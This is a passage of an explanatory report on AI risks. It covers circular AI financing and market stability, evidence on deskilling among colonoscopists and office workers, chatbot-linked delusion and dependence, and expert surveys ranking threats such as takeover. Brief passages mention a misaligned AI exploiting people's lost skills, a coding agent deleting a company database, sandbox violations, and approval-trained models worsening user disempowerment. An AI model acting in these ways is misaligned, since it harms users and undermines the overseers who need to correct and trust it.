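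The Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In circular financing, a supplier provides money that its customers use, directly or indirectly, to buy its products. Imagine a chipmaker, an AI developer and a cloud company:

1. The chipmaker invests $10 billion in the developer.
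2. The developer agrees to pay the cloud company $30 billion for computing. It pays $10 billion at once and expects to earn the other $20 billion from its own customers.
3. The cloud company borrows $20 billion on the strength of this agreement, adds the developer's $10 billion, and buys $30 billion of chips from the chipmaker.

The chipmaker now reports $30 billion in sales, although the developer's customers haven't paid anything yet. A third of the money is the chipmaker's own, and the rest comes from lenders. This is why the ECB says circular financing makes real demand hard to judge.

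Suppose the developer's customers pay only $8 billion instead of $20 billion, and both the developer and the cloud company go bankrupt. The chipmaker loses its $10 billion investment. The lenders receive the $8 billion plus the proceeds from selling the used chips. If the chips sell for only $4 billion because other cloud companies are selling chips too, the lenders lose $8 billion. A $12 billion shortfall in customers' payments has caused $18 billion of losses at companies that never dealt with those customers, and the chipmaker has also lost two buyers.

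Guarantees change who bears the loss. If the chipmaker had guaranteed the cloud company's loan, the lenders would be safe and the chipmaker would lose the whole $18 billion. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that Nvidia's support for other companies in its supply chain has raised fears of a "Bank of Nvidia".

If the developer's customers had paid the expected $20 billion, the lenders would have recovered their money and the chipmaker would own part of a successful company. The danger is that three companies and their lenders all depend on the same sales forecast, even though they may look like separate investments.

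Bloomberg reports that some private lenders have already become choosier about AI projects, and the Bank of England says trouble at one company can affect financing for similar projects. This is early support for the idea that a market crash could slow AI progress by cutting off its funding.

### AI in trading itself

Regulators have less evidence about AI that makes financial decisions than about AI companies' debts. The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that many firms could misjudge the same risk if they used models with the same weakness. Each firm might manage its own risks well while their collective behaviour endangered the financial system. For example, if ten banks used one flawed model to assess borrowers, they could all lend too much to the same kind of customer. Unlike in a flash crash, the losses might take years to appear.

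The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report focused on how authorities should monitor the use of AI and on financial firms' dependence on a few suppliers. In November 2026, the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial institutions not to rely on one provider for critical software.

Officials have also begun to doubt that people can supervise AI agents closely enough. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to expect a human to be involved in every action an agent takes, and suggested that AI might need its own rules. In the 2010 crash, the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, so a person who had to approve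 each trade would either have stopped the program from working or approved trades without thinking.

These are warnings about what could happen, not findings about a crash that AI traders caused. To judge how likely such a crash is, regulators would need to know which models firms use and how those models behave when prices fall.

### What a pause in trading can stop

Circuit breakers work best against fast feedback between programs, because a pause interrupts the chain of sales. After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. In December 2018, the Chicago exchange CME imposed several ten-second pauses when share futures fell steeply at the start of an overnight session. According to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), CME accepted orders that set a limit on the price but rejected orders to trade at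 any price, so a program that sold without regard to price, like the one in 2010, would have had to wait.

CME said the pauses prevented a steeper fall, but nobody can know what would have happened that night without them. The effect of the five-second pause in 2010 is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reported prices for a popular S&P 500 fund arrived with growing delays during the crash. The recovery began just after the system started to label these reports as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again, and the pause may have helped only by giving the data time to catch up.

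A pause on one exchange can also send sellers to other exchanges. According to CME Group, shares of Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling during the 2010 crash after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, because orders moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers.

Circuit breakers do much less about overinvestment. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. An index that fell 3% a day for ten days would lose 26% of its value without reaching any of these limits. Halts also don't remove the reason for selling. In March 2020, as Covid spread, US exchanges halted trading four times, and the S&P 500 still fell about a third from its February peak.

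In the circular financing example, the developer's customers would be $12 billion short even if the stock exchange closed. Lenders could protect themselves only beforehand, by finding out who had guaranteed what and lending less. Regulators can require companies to disclose such guarantees and make banks hold more capital against loans that depend on them.

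## Skills at work and mental health among AI users

Researchers can rarely randomize which workers are exposed to AI, so most evidence on whether experienced workers lose skills is observational.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI program that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had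 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the whole fall, doctors working without it would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but AI was not the only thing that changed.

- On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity to treat people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.
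- Busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long they spent looking while withdrawing the camera.
- The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but not for age differences within those two groups.
- Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest. An unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nobody's skill changes.

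The clinics also had no record of why more than a third of patients were examined. This matters because detection varies with the reason for the examination. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in its Norwegian data found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of patients with symptoms. At those rates, about 22 in every 100 patients would have to move from the first group to the second to lower detection by 6 percentage points. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

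Doctors in the Polish study also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients they examined with AI, compared with 28.4% of patients they had examined without it a few months earlier, although AI raised detection in most randomised trials. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive in every examination.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

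*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the number fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result, though the estimate was less precise. It is more reassuring that the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

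A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Data from clinics that never adopted AI would have helped. If detection there had fallen by 4 points over the same months, for example, only 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to AI.

### Two studies that found no loss

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

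| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss. AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

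The timing also differs, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have paid less attention without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. That would also explain how detection could fall within three months among doctors with decades of experience.

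Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, likewise found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI over three years at a single centre. However, the team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes, and doctors' skills could have improved in that time for other reasons. Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill among colonoscopists is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about jobs in which AI does more of the thinking.

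### Office workers, programmers and pilots

Evidence from office work comes mostly from surveys. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 usable examples from their work. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves.

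This measures how much thinking people remember doing rather than their ability to think. Checking a reliable tool less often can also be sensible. If an assistant makes one mistake in 1,000 meeting summaries, an employee who reads every summary twice is probably wasting time.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and found that heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. The survey can't show which came first, since people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. The sample was also unusual, since almost half the participants had doctorates. The article gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. In a *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a different table, which had been a duplicate, and said the conclusions were unaffected. The study is weak evidence of a link between AI use and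 critical thinking, and no evidence that AI reduces critical thinking.

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and many had moved from creating software to checking it. Programmers could lose skill with less practice, but the study did not test skill.

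*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of a call centre whose AI assistant broke down. During the outage, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, even those who seldom practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If this applies elsewhere, AI may be a bigger threat to skill than earlier machines were, because it takes over thinking tasks, where the pilots' skills had faded most.

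### Test scores across whole populations

If AI had already damaged thinking across society, large international tests might show it. Some scores have fallen, but the falls began too early to be evidence of this. In the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and reading scores by about 10. Reading scores had peaked in 2012 and science scores in 2009. Almost all the pupils tested in 2022 took the test before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year.

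Declines in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills are similarly hard to attribute to AI. Literacy fell in 11 countries and rose only in Finland and Denmark between the first round, which began in 2011, and the second, which began in September 2022. Chatbots became available only in the last months of that period. Smartphones, migration, ageing and, for pupils, school closures all came earlier and are possible causes.

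Later rounds can cover years of chatbot use, but lower scores alone would not show that AI was the cause. If reading scores were already falling by 2 points a year, a further fall of 6 points over three years would only continue the trend. Researchers would need to find a steeper fall concentrated among pupils who used AI to avoid practice.

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, and the link remained after adjusting for education, income and health. But people whose memory is failing may give up their devices, which would produce the same pattern. The participants also learned to read, write and calculate long before chatbots existed. The result is good evidence against the idea that digital technology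 in general causes dementia, but it can't show how a child who always has a chatbot will develop.

### Dependence and delusions

Chatbots can harm users' mental health without affecting their skills. An accountant could become attached to an AI companion and remain excellent at accounting. A colleague who lets AI do all the accounts could lose the skill without becoming attached to the program. The two problems also need different remedies, since practising without AI would not help someone whose chatbot confirms a delusion.

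Psychiatrists have described such delusions in individual patients. Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported in 2025 on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Its replies included reassurance that she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. This case makes it plausible that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but it can't show whether she would have become ill without the chatbot or how often such cases occur.

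OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

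These figures are over a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. They also count people who showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with 800 million users will have many users with psychosis, even if it harms nobody. To estimate the harm, OpenAI could introduce a safer model to randomly chosen users first and check whether signs of crisis became rarer among them.

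*Who's in Charge?* covered 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study found a severe potential for disempowerment, which includes distorted beliefs about reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models to win users' approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

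Evidence on dependence is mostly correlational. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which people who spent more time using the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But people who are already lonely may seek out a chatbot. In a survey of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps, loneliness and fear of being judged were linked to addiction. Chatbot addiction is not yet a formal diagnosis, and nobody has good data on how many people have it.

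### Does AI safety research neglect these harms?

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI researchers and companies pay too little attention to cognitive and mental health. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 in 2025 concerned either subject. Two were about addiction and none about deskilling, although more than 2,000 papers dealt with AI safety. Company documents also contained little about addiction or deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including that these harms are harder to identify than a violent image and that companies have little commercial reason to discourage use.

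Their count is convincing for technical AI research, even if a keyword search misses some papers. But it doesn't cover medical journals, where the colonoscopy studies appeared, or the human-computer interaction conference where Lee and colleagues published. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues also has a section on risks to human autonomy. The neglect is therefore greatest among the people who build and train the models, which matters because they could change how chatbots respond.

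Chalkidis and Søgaard's description of the harm is less well supported. They write that AI substantially reduced the Polish doctors' ability, but Budzyń and colleagues told critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. A small number of papers also can't show that a problem is serious. The better argument for more research is that so little is known about tools that hundreds of millions of people use. Research is most urgent on delusions and suicide, where even a small effect could mean many deaths and developers already have the data to look for one.

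### When lost skills would become a catastrophe

Lee and colleagues cite an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the exceptions, but people stay prepared for exceptions by doing routine work. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

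That disaster involved one aircraft, while thousands of others flew safely. For lost skills to cause a catastrophe, AI would have to fail in many places at once, in work that society can't do without, at a time when too few people could still do that work unaided. Suppose 1,000 hospitals depend on AI, and each loses it on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day is affected, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals share a supplier whose failures hit everyone together, then about once every 1,000 days, or almost three years, all of them lose AI on the same day.

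If an AI gave wrong answers and nobody was skilled enough to notice, that would be worse than an outage, which is at least obvious. A misaligned system could also exploit this lack of skill.

Experienced doctors who are out of practice could probably regain their skills fairly quickly, but those who never learned to work without AI would need teachers. Once the last generation trained without AI had retired, there might be no teachers left. This would take decades, so institutions have time to prevent it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend regular practice with AI switched off and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. They think it is harmless for skills to shift towards other tasks unless people can no longer cope when the AI is missing or misleading. The checks would reveal such a loss while colleagues could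 still teach the skill.

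## Expert forecasts and surveys that compare the threats

Most tests, trials and incidents concern only one or two of the five threats, and their results can't be compared directly. For example, nobody can say whether a 17% fall in test scores is worse than a 3.1% rate of sandbox violations. Researchers who want to rank the threats therefore ask people to judge them all on one scale.

### How the Delphi study worked

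The largest attempt at a comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the 24 risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again.

1. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about and could explain their ratings.
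2. In October, they saw how the group had answered, with the anonymous explanations, and could change their ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with October's results.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Giving 15 points to "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

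Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds clear up misunderstandings, but neither corrects a bias the whole group shares. The participants were risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and they rated only their own fields, where they may be especially worried. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

### The five threats in the results

The table matches the study's categories to the five threats. The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. The 17% for misalignment follows from Saeri and colleagues' report that safeguards would lower that figure by 8 points to 9%.

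| Threat | Closest category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway intelligence | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Runaway intelligence | Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Takeover | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Civil discord | False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Civil discord | Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |
| Market chaos | Multi-agent risks | Over 5% | Over 5% |
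| Cognitive decline | Overreliance; loss of human agency | Over 5% | Over 5% |

These categories match the five threats only loosely. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion, hacking and weapons design as well as AI's ability to develop AI, so 21.5% is not the chance of an intelligence explosion. "False information" means errors that AI spreads unintentionally. Propaganda and the loss of a shared reality, which are closer to civil discord, fall under separate categories. About 22% of the experts put each of them among their top three concerns.

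No category covers a crash caused by overinvestment. The experts rated finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, but that rating concerns what AI could do to banks and insurers, not how likely a crash is.

The misalignment figure also can't be read as the chance of a takeover, because the experts had very different events in mind. One said that a coding agent deleting a company's database would count as an AI pursuing its own goal. Another expected many narrow systems to do smaller kinds of damage, and some doubted that AI has goals.

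Safeguards appear to lower the risks at the top of the table by the most percentage points, but those risks also started highest. In proportion, the chance of catastrophe drops by nearly half for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and false information, but by only about two-fifths for the concentration of power, from 18% to 11%. The experts' comments suggest this is because the companies that would have to share power gain from keeping it.

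Adding these figures up would be a mistake. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all depended on the same event. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

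### What the study counted as a catastrophe

A risk reached the top level if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally serious harm of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Treating a million deaths as equal to a $100 billion loss implies that a life is worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of more than $13 million per life when it decides whether a safety measure is worth the cost. At that figure, a million deaths would be about 130 times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

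An ordinary market fall could pass the financial threshold. A company worth $5 trillion loses $100 billion when its shares fall by 2%, and the companies in the Nasdaq index lost $4 trillion in one week of November 2026. The scale's full wording is stricter because it describes the top financial level as "economic collapse". An expert who followed the wording would therefore give a market fall few points for catastrophe, while one who followed the dollar threshold would give it nearly all of them.

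Some experts objected to the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. One calculated that it would be met if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, even in a future that went well for almost everyone. Another wrote that AI-aided scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold even lower, at $10 billion, and raised it after people who tried out the survey pointed out that some existing harms were larger. They acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

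This affects the comparison between threats more than it affects any single figure. Suppose two risks each have a 15% chance of catastrophe, but a catastrophe from the first would almost certainly mean a $100 billion loss and one from the second would mean millions of deaths. They look equal in the table, though few people would consider them equally bad. Threats that cost many people a little money will tend to look too serious relative to takeover, which can't score above the top level even though it could kill or disempower everyone.

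News reports can make the problem worse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and mentions the $100 billion alternative only later.

The study's overall severity ranking also obscures how likely each risk is to cause a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighting each level by the probability the experts gave it. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm (up to 99 deaths) therefore scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing almost nothing or killing more than a million people. This is how false information could score 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, even though the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

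Cognitive decline fares worst on this scale. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or about harms the scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers skill, judgement or mental health. An expert who expected a whole generation to stop learning mathematics would have had to rate that harm in terms of deaths, money or lost rights. The five-year limit also leaves out much of the damage from slow harms. One expert described overreliance as a silent erosion of judgement that becomes very hard to reverse, and most of that damage would come after 2030.

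The low rank suggests that few experts expect cognitive decline to cause mass deaths or huge losses by 2030, but it is weak evidence that the threat is minor.

### Estimates of extinction

In other surveys, respondents estimate the chance of extinction directly, which avoids the problem of comparing deaths with dollars. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38%.

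Tournament participants also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2030, and the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These are far below the Delphi figures, but the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths. The two sets of estimates are compatible if most of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind were financial or killed far fewer people.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a broader question, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no end date. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A minority of very high answers can produce a gap like this. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 100%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14.5%.

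The wording of the question mattered too. Other researchers, asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment because humans couldn't control AI, gave a median answer of 10%. The two answers can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers may have found the second question more vivid because it named a cause.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question to people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, which lasted about an hour, the median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

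People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, so the 70% is weak evidence of what the public believes. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates during the talk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Newcomers also became more confident, though an hour of argument had given them no new measurements of what AI does. Ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to sway, but the result is a reason to be careful with estimates from anyone who first heard the argument recently.

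### Forecast dates

In November 2026, forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI much earlier. Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, settled on 2027 for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group now also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main reason was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

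These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how much harm it will cause, but they matter for the Delphi study because its experts gave their final answers a year earlier. Suppose an expert had seen a 40% chance that AI able to take over would exist by 2030, and a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it existed. The overall risk would be 8%. If the new forecasts persuaded the expert to raise the first figure to 80%, the risk would double to 16%, even if the expert's view of how safe the systems were stayed the same. The estimates for cognitive decline would change much less, since the tools that could cause it are already in use.

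Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress before. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade ahead of a 2021 forecast. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters on AI based on their record on other subjects, though it doesn't prove that the latest dates are right.

### What expert judgement adds

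Judgement is most useful for threats with no track record, because it can show where people disagree. *Why They Disagree* compared the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of pairings, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether society could recover from AI's failures.

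Evidence on recovery could therefore change minds in principle, but when an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion, their views barely converged.

Expert estimates also aren't independent of the other evidence. If an expert raises an estimate from 5% to 10% because of a laboratory test, citing both the test and the new estimate counts the test twice. The estimates can't show how much of a risk comes from AI, either. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asks whether the probabilities would have been much different if they had covered all sources of risk. If criminals would have caused $100 billion of damage through cyberattacks anyway, a high probability for AI-aided attacks might only mean that criminals now use AI for everything. The Delphi study included no comparison with a world without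 AI, and one participant complained that this made the question unclear.

The estimates will become more useful once researchers can check them. Experts' answers to questions that can be settled within a year, such as whether an AI agent will cause more than $1 billion of damage, would show which experts to trust on similar questions. A good record on those would still be only a partial guide to how far to trust an expert's forecast of extinction, which nobody could check if it came true.

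### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Many people support action against the most extreme risk. In a July 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed. Agreeing is easy, though, and neither survey measured what people would give up to reduce the risk.

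Critics fear that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

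This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry. But the evidence comes from reactions to a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

It also leaves open what happens in institutions, which have fixed amounts of time and money. A voter can worry about both takeover and deskilling, but a legislative committee with time for only ten hearings must choose their topics. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that leading AI conferences published thousands of safety papers and none on deskilling. This could be because concern about takeover drew attention away from deskilling, or because the field never had much interest in it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether funders or regulators that suddenly took up extinction risk then spent less on present harms, compared with similar bodies that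 did not take it up.
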